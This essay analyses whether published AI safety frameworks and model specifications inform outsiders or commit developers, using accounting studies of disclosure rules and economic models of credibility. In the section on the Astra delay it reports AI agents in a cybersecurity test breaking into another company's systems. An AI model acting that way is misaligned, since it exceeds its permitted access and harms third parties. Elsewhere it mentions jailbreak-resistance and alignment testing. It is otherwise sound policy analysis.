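# Published AI safety policies: do they inform outsiders or bind the firm?

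## What AI developers publish, and two ways it could matter

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies about them. A frontier safety framework describes which dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and what safeguards follow if a model has them. A model specification describes how the developer's models should behave when people use them. Most of these documents began as voluntary commitments, and the companies can rewrite them. Publication could matter because outsiders act on what they learn from the documents. It could also matter because publishing leads the developer to do something it would otherwise have skipped. Accounting researchers faced the same question with company reports and found ways to separate the two effects.

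### Frameworks, system cards and specifications

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, it describes thresholds for what a model can do and attaches safeguards to them. A model crosses the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must not release such a model to outside users until its protections against misuse meet a set standard. A model crosses the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

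OpenAI first judged a model, Astra, to be over a Critical threshold in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

A framework is a general policy written in advance. Developers report the results for a particular model in its system card, which they publish with the model and which describes its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on the model's resistance to users who try to talk it out of its restrictions, its tendency to state falsehoods, and alignment tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

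Specifications deal with more ordinary matters. In one example from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first making the user justify the venture ethically. Some rules are fixed, so no user can get help making a bomb, while others are defaults that a user can change, for example by asking to be insulted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, present it as a description of the company's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Models can fall short of such intentions, and OpenAI warns in its *Model Spec* (2025) that the models it has on the market "do not yet fully reflect" the text.

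### How publication spread

Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

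Governments then asked for more such policies. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They kept the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change publicly.

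Four more companies joined later. METR, the evaluation organisation that introduced the idea of such policies, lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Six of the sixteen original signatories are missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR may have counted strictly, but by its count these six had not published a framework ten months after the deadline, although publishing was the easiest of their commitments.

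Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. One is California, where since January 2026 the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

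Developers also publish compliance frameworks to meet legal duties, and these may differ from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI (2026) issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover its duties in California and the European Union. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary, and the company deals with statutory duties in separate documents. The consequences of breaking a promise therefore depend on which document it was in.

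### Information and commitment

The information effect of a disclosure is the change caused by outsiders knowing its content. The commitment effect is the change caused by the firm being held to a course, with no change in what outsiders know. The terms come from *The commitment effect versus information effect of disclosure* (Cheng, Liao and Zhang, 2013), a study of small American companies after a rule change allowed them to report less to investors. Shares in companies that kept reporting as much as before became harder to trade, even though investors had lost no information and the companies had lost only the obligation to report. Yin, studying the same rule, found that even companies that kept reporting in full ran a higher risk of default.

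Those companies had been under a commitment to disclose, which required them to keep reporting whatever the news. People who argue about AI policies usually mean a commitment to act, which requires the developer to do what it wrote. Because the word "commitment" is used for both, it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. A company can fully honour a commitment to disclose while dropping every safeguard it announced, as long as it reports that it dropped them. Investors may well pay for the assurance that next year's accounts will appear, but that does not show that a published threshold would stop a developer from releasing a model.

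Anthropic has hoped for both effects. Looking back in February 2026 on the purposes of its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed "an internal forcing function", a commitment to act that would compel the company to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. Its other hopes depended on informing outsiders. It hoped rivals would see the policy and adopt similar ones, and that evidence that a model had reached a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act.

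In the revision it announced on the same occasion, Anthropic committed itself more firmly to reporting on risks than to meeting its goals for safeguards. The company now requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers its models pose and the protections in place. But many of its planned safeguards became "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, against which it will grade itself.

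### One promise, followed through

Marlow, an invented developer, publishes a promise not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen until a filter for such requests has passed an outside test. A year later, its new model has that ability and the filter needs another three months. Releasing the model immediately would earn Marlow $200 million more than waiting.

Suppose first that customers merely read the promise. A hospital chain likes it and signs up. A biology laboratory, worried that the filter will block legitimate work, goes to a competitor. These are information effects, and they can also change what the firm does. If enough hospitals sign up, Marlow has a reason to put more engineers on the filter. But suppose also that nobody will leave, sue or fine the company if it releases early. Then nothing stops Marlow from releasing early for the $200 million,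 and it does. The hospital chain was perhaps naive to trust the promise. If a firm can break a promise without consequences, a careful reader will believe it only with some other reason to think it true, so the information effect partly depends on what makes the promise credible.

Now suppose the hospitals have contracts that let them leave and reclaim their fees, which would cost Marlow $300 million. The published text and its readers are the same, but Marlow waits, because it will not lose $300 million to gain $200 million. This difference in Marlow's conduct is the commitment effect. The effect depends on the sums involved, since Marlow would still break the promise if the contracts exposed it to a loss of only $150 million.

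Marlow might also rewrite the policy before the release, if the contracts allow it. Suppose that announcing the change would cost it $50 million in lost goodwill. This loss from openly changing a policy is the revision cost. Marlow would then revise the policy and release the model, losing $50 million instead of $300 million. So the promise binds the firm only if breaking it and revising it would each cost more than the firm would gain.

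If nobody acts on the promise and Marlow loses nothing by dropping it, the company releases the model and the document has changed nothing.

A commitment to disclose gives another result. Suppose the law obliges Marlow only to publish its test results and the state of its filter with each release. Marlow can release the model on time, report that the filter is not ready, and still comply fully. But if it expects enough hospitals to leave when they read the report, it will wait for the filter, just as if the law had required it to.

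### Describing what the firm would do anyway

Marlow's insurer may also refuse to cover a model without the filter, in which case the company would have waited the three months even if it had published nothing. The delay would look the same to outsiders as a kept promise, but the policy would only have described Marlow's plan, not caused the delay. Readers may still learn something from that description and act on it, so this possibility is an alternative to the commitment effect but does not rule out the information effect.

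Developers' own accounts of their documents are largely consistent with the view that the documents inform outsiders about what a company would do anyway. OpenAI calls its specification "descriptive" in many ways, though also a target, and usually aims to write it zero to three months ahead of how its models currently behave, so much of the text will describe decisions the company has already made. Anthropic's current policy contains plans the company expects to achieve regardless of what any other company does. That is close to a forecast, although having the policy may be part of why the company expects to achieve them.

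The delay to Astra shows how hard the cases are to tell apart. OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI slowed down and built them, as it would if the framework were a commitment to act. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown: early evidence that Astra might cross the threshold, and an incident in which AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After that incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. A developer whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has good reason to stop and tighten its security even without a framework. To credit the framework with the delay, one would have to know what OpenAI would have done without it.

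Insiders are better placed to judge that. Anthropic reports that it developed better classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) to comply with its policy on chemical and biological weapons. This is direct testimony that a policy changed what a firm did, and it deserves some weight, although Anthropic also has the most reason to want the policy to look effective.

### What each use asks of the document

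A document that works by informing people should be accurate, and the developer should update it whenever the facts change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* removed outdated guidance for an older generation of models. If a rule had made that edit difficult, readers would have kept studying instructions that no longer applied.

A policy that works by binding the firm should be hard to change, especially when following it becomes burdensome, because that is when the firm most wants to change it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical capabilities. Eleven days later, it announced that it would revise the framework that defines those capabilities. The announcement gave prompt and useful notice to people who read the framework for information, but anyone relying on it as a constraint would want to know whether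 the revision loosens a rule just as that rule starts to restrict the firm. OpenAI described the change as building on the existing framework and extending beyond it.

The two aims also conflict when a policy is drafted. A developer that expects to answer for every sentence has a reason to write fewer and vaguer ones, which tell outsiders less. One partial solution is to make a policy easy to tighten and hard to loosen, though people will not always agree on which of the two a given edit does. Another is to allow any change that the firm makes publicly, as the Seoul signatories agreed to do. OpenAI makes a similar case for published rules, writing that "they constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". How much they constrain it depends on whether anyone who notices a change can penalize the company for it.

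## How accounting research separated commitment from information

To isolate a commitment effect, researchers need firms whose disclosures to outsiders stay the same when an obligation to disclose begins or ends, and such cases are rare. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, surveyed research on disclosure rules and concluded that evidence of their causal effects is scarce, partly because researchers struggle to find comparable firms unaffected by a rule. The American rule change that Cheng and colleagues studied came close to isolating the commitment effect.

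### Why an obligation to report has a value of its own

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $110 or $90, with equal chances, and one trader in five already knows which. A dealer in the share cannot tell who these traders are. They buy only when the share is worth $110, so every buy order is weak evidence of the higher value, and the dealer must charge $102 to break even. By the same reasoning, the dealer pays only $98 to anyone who sells. The $4 gap is the bid-ask spread. An ordinary shareholder who has to sell gets $2 less than the share's average value of $100, and that $2 covers the dealer's losses to traders who know more.

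If the company publishes accounts that reduce the uncertainty from $10 to $2 in either direction, the seller's loss falls to 40 cents, which is an information effect.

Suppose an investor reads this year's accounts, buys a share today and plans to sell it in a year. If the law requires the company to publish accounts again next year, she expects to lose 40 cents when she sells. If the company may stop, and she thinks there is an even chance that it will, she expects to lose $1.20, the average of 40 cents and $2. She will therefore pay 80 cents less for the share today, although she has read the same accounts. That 80 cents is the value of the commitment to disclose. She may be too optimistic, since a company that can choose will be most tempted to stop reporting in a bad year.

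*A Re-examination of the Cost of Capital Benefits from Higher Quality Disclosure* credits Diamond and Verrecchia (1991), among others, with the theory that disclosure makes shares easier to trade and so lowers the return investors demand. Leuz and Verrecchia (1999), in *The economic consequences of increased disclosure*, looked for the effect of a commitment to disclose more. Earlier American studies had given mixed results, perhaps because American companies already disclosed so much that a little more made no difference. Leuz and Verrecchia studied Germany, where some firms had switched from German accounting rules to international or American standards, which required them to disclose more.

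Sackley (2002), in *The Economic Consequences of Increased Disclosure (Digest Summary)*, reports that switching to the international or American standard cut the bid-ask spread by an average of 35% and raised daily trading by 50%. Share price volatility did not change overall, though it rose for rarely traded companies. It made no difference which of the two standards a firm chose, and Leuz and Verrecchia took this as a strong sign that the commitment mattered more than the choice of standard.

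The German evidence doesn't fully support that inference. When firms switched, they both published more and committed to keep doing so. Both standards require much more disclosure than the German rules, so the extra information alone could narrow spreads equally under either one. Firms also chose whether to switch, and a firm may well switch when its prospects are improving anyway.

### A rule that removed only the obligation

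American listed companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can penalize them for leaving out what the rules require. From 2008, the SEC let companies choose whether to shorten or omit some items, including market risks and executives' pay, if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares.

The rule produced three groups of firms: eligible firms that reported less (cutters), eligible firms that kept reporting in full (keepers), and larger firms above the threshold, which still had to report in full. Comparing the outcomes of keepers and larger firms measures the commitment effect, because both told investors as much as before but only the keepers were no longer required to. The difference between cutters and keepers measures the information effect, since neither group had to report in full and only the cutters withheld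 anything.

Cheng and colleagues found that the keepers' shares became harder to trade, especially at firms with higher agency costs, the losses owners suffer when managers serve their own interests. This fits the commitment explanation, because investors who distrust a firm's managers have the most reason to worry that the firm could stop reporting. In Eller College's *The Effect of Relaxed SEC Regulations on Market Liquidity* (2017), Cheng explains that a keeper "can choose to reduce the level of disclosure at any moment", so people looking for a long-term investment may stay away.

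The SEC ran its own test ten years later, when it was extending the exemption to larger companies, and did not find a clear loss. *Smaller Reporting Company Definition* (2018) compares newly eligible firms with slightly larger firms that never qualified, and with very small firms that could already report less. The newly eligible firms' shares traded slightly less often relative to both groups, but the differences were not statistically significant. But the share of ownership held by institutional investors, such as pension funds, fell by 5.2 percentage points more in the newly eligible firms than in the larger ones, and by 2.2 points more than in the very small ones. Audit fees also fell by $22,000 to $32,000 more per firm than in the comparison groups.

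These results conflict less than they seem to. The SEC pooled cutters and keepers, and how often a share changes hands is a crude guide to what each trade costs. A statistically insignificant fall also doesn't rule out a real effect. Still, if losing the obligation had made these shares much harder to trade, the SEC's test would probably have picked up some of it. Cheng and colleagues provide good evidence that the commitment effect exists, but weaker evidence that it is large.

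### Default risk among cutters, keepers and larger firms

Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced disclosure and default risk*, applied the three-group design to the risk that a firm fails to pay its debts. They checked the 2008 annual reports of 552 eligible firms by hand and found that 347 had cut their disclosure, leaving 205 keepers. They matched eligible firms with larger ones that had similar assets, debts, profits and share performance, and compared how each group's default risk changed between 2007 and 2008. They repeated the analysis for 2017 and 2018, when the SEC raised the threshold to $250 million.

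Their estimates of the extra rise in default risk are as follows, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Effect measured | 2007–08 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible firms against larger firms | Both together | 0.172 (0.033) | 0.090 (0.027) |
| Keepers against larger firms | Commitment | 0.178 (0.038) | 0.072 (0.030) |
| Cutters against keepers | Information | 0.180 (0.001) | 0.082 (0.016) |

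The first figure, 0.172, is about 17 percentage points, because Yin and colleagues measure default risk as a probability between 0 and 1. They describe it as about 17 basis points, which would be a hundredth as much. In a separate comparison of firms just above and just below the threshold, they found a rise of 0.042, which they call both "4 basis points" and an increase of about 70% on the average risk of 6%. The 70% is correct only if the rise is about 4 percentage points, since 4 basis points would be less than 1% of the average risk.

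On the correct scale, the effects are enormous. A keeper that lost a legal obligation, and went on behaving as if it still had it, would have become 18 percentage points more likely to default within a year. This is hard to believe if one pictures actual bankruptcies, but Yin and colleagues did not count bankruptcies. They calculated each firm's risk from its share price and its debts, using a standard formula:

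distance to default = [ln((E + D) / D) + r − σ²/2] / σ

E is the market value of the firm's shares, D is its short-term debt plus half its long-term debt, r is the return on its shares over the past year, and σ is the volatility of its assets. The probability of default is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below minus the distance, so a greater distance means a lower probability.

For a firm with shares worth $60 million, debts of $40 million, volatility of 50% and a share price that has not moved in a year, the formula gives a default probability of about 6%. If the share price halves and nothing else changes, the probability rises to about 55%. The measure therefore follows share prices closely, and share prices collapsed in 2008.

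Even among the larger firms, which had lost no obligation, the measure rose by about 0.29 that year after adjustment for the firms' characteristics. The commitment estimate of 0.178 is on top of that rise. Matching makes the groups alike in size and debt, but not necessarily in how easily they could borrow when banks stopped lending, and a small difference in access to credit could have mattered a great deal in 2008. The later estimate therefore deserves more weight. In 2018 the larger firms' risk fell slightly, and the keepers still did worse by 0.072. With a standard error of 0.030, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.01 and 0.13.

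The 2008 estimates also do not add up. Every eligible firm lost the obligation, and 347 of the 552 also withheld information, so the total effect should be near 0.178 plus 63% of 0.180, or about 0.29. Yin and colleagues report 0.172, which is lower than their estimate for the keepers alone. If the total and the keepers' figure are both right, the cutters did slightly better than the keepers, and withholding information did no harm. If the total and the information figure are right, the commitment effect shrinks to about 0.06. Each comparison used a different set of firms, so the numbers need not match exactly, but the gap of 0.12 is more than three times the standard error of either the total or the keepers' figure. The standard error for the information effect, 0.001, is so much smaller than the others that it may be a misprint.

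The 2018 figures are consistent only if about 22% of the eligible firms cut their disclosure. Wang (2023), in *The Economic Consequences of Disclosure Deregulation*, studied the same change and found that 70% of newly eligible firms cut theirs, though in a different sample.

Wang also gives a reason to doubt that the missing information mattered much. She measured how far share prices moved in the three days from the filing of an annual report, because a report with useful news should move them. The cutters' reports moved prices no less than before, relative to keepers, firms that never qualified or firms that had qualified all along. Only the reports of firms that dropped the section on market risks became less useful, and only relative to two of the three groups. If most of the deleted text was of little use to investors, it is odd that deleting it raised default risk by 8 percentage points.

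Firms also chose whether to cut. As Wang points out, those that kept reporting may have done so because they expected more harm from cutting. Keepers would then be the firms that most depended on investors' trust, and the estimates would exaggerate how much losing the obligation harms a typical firm. The bias could also run the other way if investors already trusted the keepers more than most firms. The keepers' investors may also have known less than before. Analysts may have stopped following a keeper even if its own report stayed the same, and the estimated effect of commitment would then include the loss of their research, which is an information effect.

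The figures in Yin and colleagues' study do not support their argument that outside scrutiny can protect a firm from the effects of reduced disclosure. They say the rise in default risk disappears among firms that use one of the four largest auditors, but the estimated rise is 0.043 for those firms and 0.034 for the rest. The first estimate is larger but less precise, so it is not statistically significant. For firms that many analysts follow, the estimate is 0.315 with a standard error of 0.255, which is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. The study therefore gives little guidance on whether outside evaluators could substitute for a legal duty to report for AI developers.

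### When voluntary reports became compulsory

The 2008 rule removed an obligation from some firms, whereas laws such as SB 53 impose one on AI developers, including those already publishing safety policies. But the same American reform also required some firms to do what they were already doing by choice. Until 2008, very small companies, with less than $25 million of shares in outside hands, could file a shorter annual report called Form 10-KSB, though some filed the full 10-K anyway. The SEC then abolished the short form, which made the 10-K compulsory for these firms.

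Cabezon (2018), in *The Effect of Mandatory Information Disclosure on Financial Constraints*, compared them with slightly larger companies, worth $25 million to $50 million by the same measure, that had always been required to file the full report. The volunteers' reports did not get longer after the change, which suggests that investors learned no more from them than before. But the firms found it easier to borrow and harder to raise money from shareholders. On indexes that score companies' own descriptions of their finances, their constraints on borrowing fell by 16% of a standard deviation and constraints on raising equity rose by 20%. They also became 14% more likely to issue debt, especially long-term debt.

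Cabezon attributes the easier borrowing to lenders' confidence that they could now monitor the firm for as long as the loan lasted. It fits this explanation that the effect on borrowing was more than three times as strong in states that gave trade secrets less protection. Disclosure is more harmful to a firm in those states, so without a legal duty, lenders had more reason to fear that the firm would stop disclosing.

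According to Cabezon, shareholders lost a signal once every company had to file the long report, because choosing to file it had set confident companies apart from those with something to hide. The effect on equity was 57% larger for the companies that most need a way to stand out, those whose products closely resembled their competitors'.

The same reasoning applies to firms that kept reporting in full after it became optional. Their choice now set them apart, which should have made their shares more attractive. Cheng and colleagues found that the shares still became harder to trade, so losing the obligation must have hurt these firms more than the signal helped them.

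Cabezon's comparison group has a serious problem, however. Cabezon treats companies worth $25 million to $50 million as unaffected by the reform, but according to the SEC, the same reform gave companies of that size the right to report less. The other studies count them among the firms that lost their obligation. The difference in borrowing could therefore mean that the volunteers gained from a new commitment, that the comparison firms suffered from losing one, or both. Any of these would show that lenders value the commitment, but the size of the effect for a firm that newly comes under an obligation remains unknown.

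The volunteers' new obligation was also weaker than it looks. The SEC treats companies under $25 million as unaffected by the new reporting exemptions because they could report less both before and after the reform. They now had to use the long form but could still leave out parts of it. The change still had some effect, since companies that moved from the short form to the long one wrote longer reports and hired more expensive auditors.

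### The same groups among AI developers

SB 53 creates groups that resemble those in the accounting studies. Early publishers had already released a frontier safety framework when the law began to require one. For them, the law turned a voluntary practice into a duty, as the end of the short form did for Cabezon's volunteers. New publishers released their first framework because the law required it, so outsiders gained a document at the same time as the developer took on an obligation. Exempt developers are too small for the duty to apply, and they give some idea of how practices would have changed without the law.

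K is the effect of the obligation, I is the effect of new information, and S is the value of the signal that early publishers lose once everyone has to publish. Early publishers change by K − S relative to exempt developers, and new publishers change by K + I. Comparing early publishers with exempt developers comes closest to isolating commitment, but it understates K by S if customers or employees used to favour developers that published voluntarily. Subtracting the early publishers' change from the new publishers' change gives I + S, which overstates the information effect by S.

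Researchers would also have to choose an outcome to measure. Investors' and lenders' reactions made sense for company accounts, where the question was whether people would trust a firm with their money. Researchers could measure the effect of a commitment to disclose by counting how often AI developers publish a system card on the day they release a model and how many of the promised test results it contains. To learn about a commitment to act, they would have to check whether developers held back models until the promised safeguards were ready. None of the accounting studies measured a comparable outcome.

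The comparison is harder for AI than for accounts, partly because early publishers did not keep the same text when the new obligation arrived. OpenAI's legal duty, for example, applies to its compliance framework, not to the policy outsiders had been reading since 2023. If a compliance framework contains weaker promises than the voluntary policy, publishing it commits the firm more strongly, but to less. Researchers would need to compare the two documents promise by promise and include only the promises that appear in both.

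AI developers that published safety policies early chose to do so, just as the companies that kept reporting chose to continue. These developers may already have been more cautious, or governments and customers may have been watching them more closely. Either could make them improve faster than exempt developers even if the law had no effect. Accounting researchers can also compare companies just below and just above a $75 million threshold and expect them to be much alike. Exempt AI developers are a poorer comparison because few developers are that close to the threshold for exemption, and a small company may never build a model that raises the question of whether to delay a release.

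Timing also complicates the comparison. In 2008, the financial crisis hit small firms just as the reporting rule changed. SB 53 took effect in the same year that OpenAI's Astra crossed a Critical threshold, which gave frontier developers new reasons for caution that exempt developers did not share. In a simple comparison, any caution prompted by the models themselves would look like an effect of the law. Europe's requirements also apply to some of the same companies, so even a real effect of regulation might not come from California's law.

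### Inference from a handful of developers

Yin and colleagues had between 225 and 598 firms in each of their comparisons, while METR's list of published frameworks has twelve developers. When so few developers are divided into groups, differences between the groups could be due to chance, however carefully researchers handle the data.

Suppose three early publishers and three exempt developers each receive a score for how much their conduct improved after the law took effect, and every early publisher scores higher than every exempt developer. A permutation test measures how likely this result would be by chance if the law had no effect, meaning each developer would have had the same score in either group. There are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six, and only one puts the three highest scores in the group under the law. That probability, the one-sided p-value, is therefore 1 in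 20, or 5%.

With six developers split into two groups of three, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 5%, which only just meets the usual standard. Reaching it requires every early publisher to outscore every exempt developer. If the lowest-scoring early publisher falls just behind the highest-scoring exempt developer, the p-value doubles to 10%. A researcher who did not predict the direction in advance must also count the opposite result, which raises the lowest possible p-value to 10%. With two developers in each group, the lowest possible p-value for a predicted direction is 1 in 6, and with four it is 1 in 70.

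Testing for both effects requires stronger evidence from each test, because a researcher who compares early publishers with exempt developers, and then new publishers with early ones, has two chances of finding an effect by chance. The simplest correction is to require significance at the 2.5% level in each test, which is impossible with groups of three.

The comparison could also easily miss a real effect. If developers' scores are normally distributed and the law improves conduct by one standard deviation, all three early publishers will outscore all three exempt developers only about a quarter of the time. Even if the law were very effective and improved conduct by two standard deviations, that would happen only about 62% of the time. Failing to find a significant difference among six developers would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the law works.

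Collecting more documents does not solve this. Three developers might publish forty system cards, but one change of management or one security incident can affect every card a company publishes that year, so the forty cards are closer to three observations than to forty. Yin and colleagues had the same problem because they observed the same firms in more than one year, and they adjusted their standard errors for it.

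The permutation test also assumes that any three of the six developers were equally likely to be covered by the law. SB 53 violates this assumption because it selects developers by size. The 5% measures how surprising the result would be if the groups were otherwise alike, so it doesn't rule out that large developers would have improved more than small ones even without the law.

Comparing promises within each developer would make better use of the small number of developers. Some developers have made certain promises in a compliance framework and other promises only in a voluntary one, so a researcher could check which kind each developer keeps more faithfully. Differences between companies would then matter less. If the law made no difference, each developer would be equally likely to do better on either kind, and the chance that all six would do better on the legally binding promises would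 be 1 in 64. However, developers write their own compliance frameworks and may include only the promises they already expected to keep.

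## How informing outsiders could change what a developer does

A published framework can change a developer's conduct through its readers only if they learn something new from it and can respond in a way that matters to the developer. The developer must also expect that response and act differently because of it.

Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, could spend $30 million on a stronger filter for requests about pathogens. Customers who bring in $400 million would prefer to buy from a company with a stronger filter. If half of them would notice from Marlow's published test results that its current filter is weak, and a fifth of those could move to a competitor, Marlow stands to lose $40 million and will build the stronger filter. If only one in ten would notice, Marlow stands to lose $8 million and will keep the weak filter, even though its customers' preferences haven't changed.

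### The readers and what they can do

Business customers can act fastest. A bank that builds a developer's model into its software can use the developer's framework to learn when the developer might restrict or withdraw the model, then arrange a replacement or switch to another developer. But frameworks mostly deal with harm to the wider public, such as an epidemic or a large cyberattack. The bank would bear little of that harm, so it has no strong reason to pay extra to prevent it.

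Staff already know more about the models than any framework reveals, but publication gives them a standard they can cite to their managers, and they know that outsiders have read it too. They can object, resign or report a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that developers respond to public criticism most when it affects hiring or relations with regulators.

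Governments can compel a developer to act, though usually slowly. Outside evaluators cannot, but they can test the claims in a framework, and other readers can act on the results. Investors can use a framework to judge a company's risk of lawsuits and delayed launches, and sell if the risk seems too high.

Rivals learn from a published policy what is feasible, and once one company has committed to a safeguard, the others find it harder to call that safeguard impractical. But the same information can lower standards. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined both let the company take competitors' weaker practices into account. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.

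### Results a firm can prove, and promises it cannot

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain why firms publish good news that they can prove, and why firms with worse news may then have to publish theirs too.

Suppose five developers have taken the same outside test, and their filters blocked 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of dangerous requests. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 50%, for each. The two best developers therefore gain by publishing. Customers can then infer that the silent three average 30%, so the developer at 50% publishes as well. The remaining two average 20%, so the developer at 30% has a reason to publish too. Customers can then work out the last developer's score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

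Customers can treat a developer's silence as a sign of a bad result only if they know that each developer has a result, nobody can lie about it, and publishing it has few drawbacks. These conditions often don't hold for AI developers. A silent developer may not have run the test at all, and a full account of how a filter fails could help attackers. Customers also can't rerun most of the tests that developers report.

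A promise to hold back a future model is even harder to believe, because nobody can prove it when it is made. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what people can learn from a better-informed party whose statements carry no direct penalty and cannot be checked, which economists call cheap talk. In their model, how much people can learn depends on how far the two sides' interests differ.

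To apply it here, put a developer's true caution on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and only the developer knowing its own. Customers want to trust the developer exactly as much as it deserves. The developer wants to be trusted slightly more than that, by an amount b, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the trust it wants. If customers believed precise claims, every developer would overstate its caution, so they can believe only rough ones. With two possible claims, "less cautious" and "more cautious", the dividing line falls at

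cut-off = 1/2 − 2b

If b is 0.1, the cut-off between the two claims is 0.3. Customers who hear "less cautious" assume the middle of the lower range, 0.15, and those who hear "more cautious" assume 0.65. A developer at 0.3 wants a trust level of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by choosing one claim over the other. Developers above or below the cut-off do best by telling the truth. At most two claims can be credible when b is 0.1, and once b reaches 0.25, customers learn nothing from the developer's claims.

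Promises in a framework may therefore be vague because a sensible reader would not believe more precise ones, and not just because of bad drafting. The model also overstates how far promises can be trusted, because it treats a developer's caution as fixed. A developer that sincerely intends to wait may change its mind when a competitor releases first. On the other hand, the result no longer holds once breaking a promise is expensive, as it was for Marlow when the hospitals could reclaim their fees.

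### Mine-safety records that were already public

Some of the best evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from mining. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform, required SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, even though those records were already public elsewhere. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change at these owners' mines with the change at similar mines whose owners were not subject to the rule.

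Safety improved more at the mines under the new rule. In a conference version of the study, Christensen and colleagues estimated that injuries and citations for safety violations both fell by about 11%. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, describes a draft that covered 151 registered owners and found 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries. The mines also became less productive, which makes it more likely that they actually changed how they worked. Inspectors issue the citations, so a mine cannot reduce them just by reporting less.

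Investors also reacted. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, links disclosure of an imminent-danger order to an average fall of 0.39% in the owner's value, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion.

The safety records were already online, so the rule's effect can't be explained by their availability alone. Christensen and colleagues think the rule probably worked by making more people aware of the records, and they cite share prices and mutual funds' holdings in support. That would still be an information effect, since the website could not inform fund managers who never opened it. But executives also had to put the figures into reports for which they were responsible, and some may have started paying attention to safety for that reason alone. The evidence from investors favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. Registered owners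 may also have faced other pressures in those years that the comparison does not remove.

For AI developers, the lesson is that where a fact appears matters, as well as whether it is public. A worrying test result deep in a system card may affect nobody until it appears on a form that a bank's purchasing department has to fill in. AI developers' safety frameworks are harder to compare than mines' safety records, however. Those records consist largely of counts, so an investor can compare two mines quickly, whereas each developer writes its own framework in its own terms.

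### What a careful reader can learn from twelve frameworks

In a study at the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to make frameworks comparable by scoring those of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises decisions about them. Researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Two colleagues then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

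Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not simply due to criteria that nobody in the industry meets.

Even after reading more than 100 pages of frameworks line by line, Stelling and colleagues often could not tell what a company would do. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. None stated a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could get around them. Nor did any company say how probable a severe harm would have to be before it judged the risk unacceptable. The researchers concluded that outsiders could not easily predict companies'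 decisions, judge whether planned responses were adequate, or tell whether a company had kept its word.

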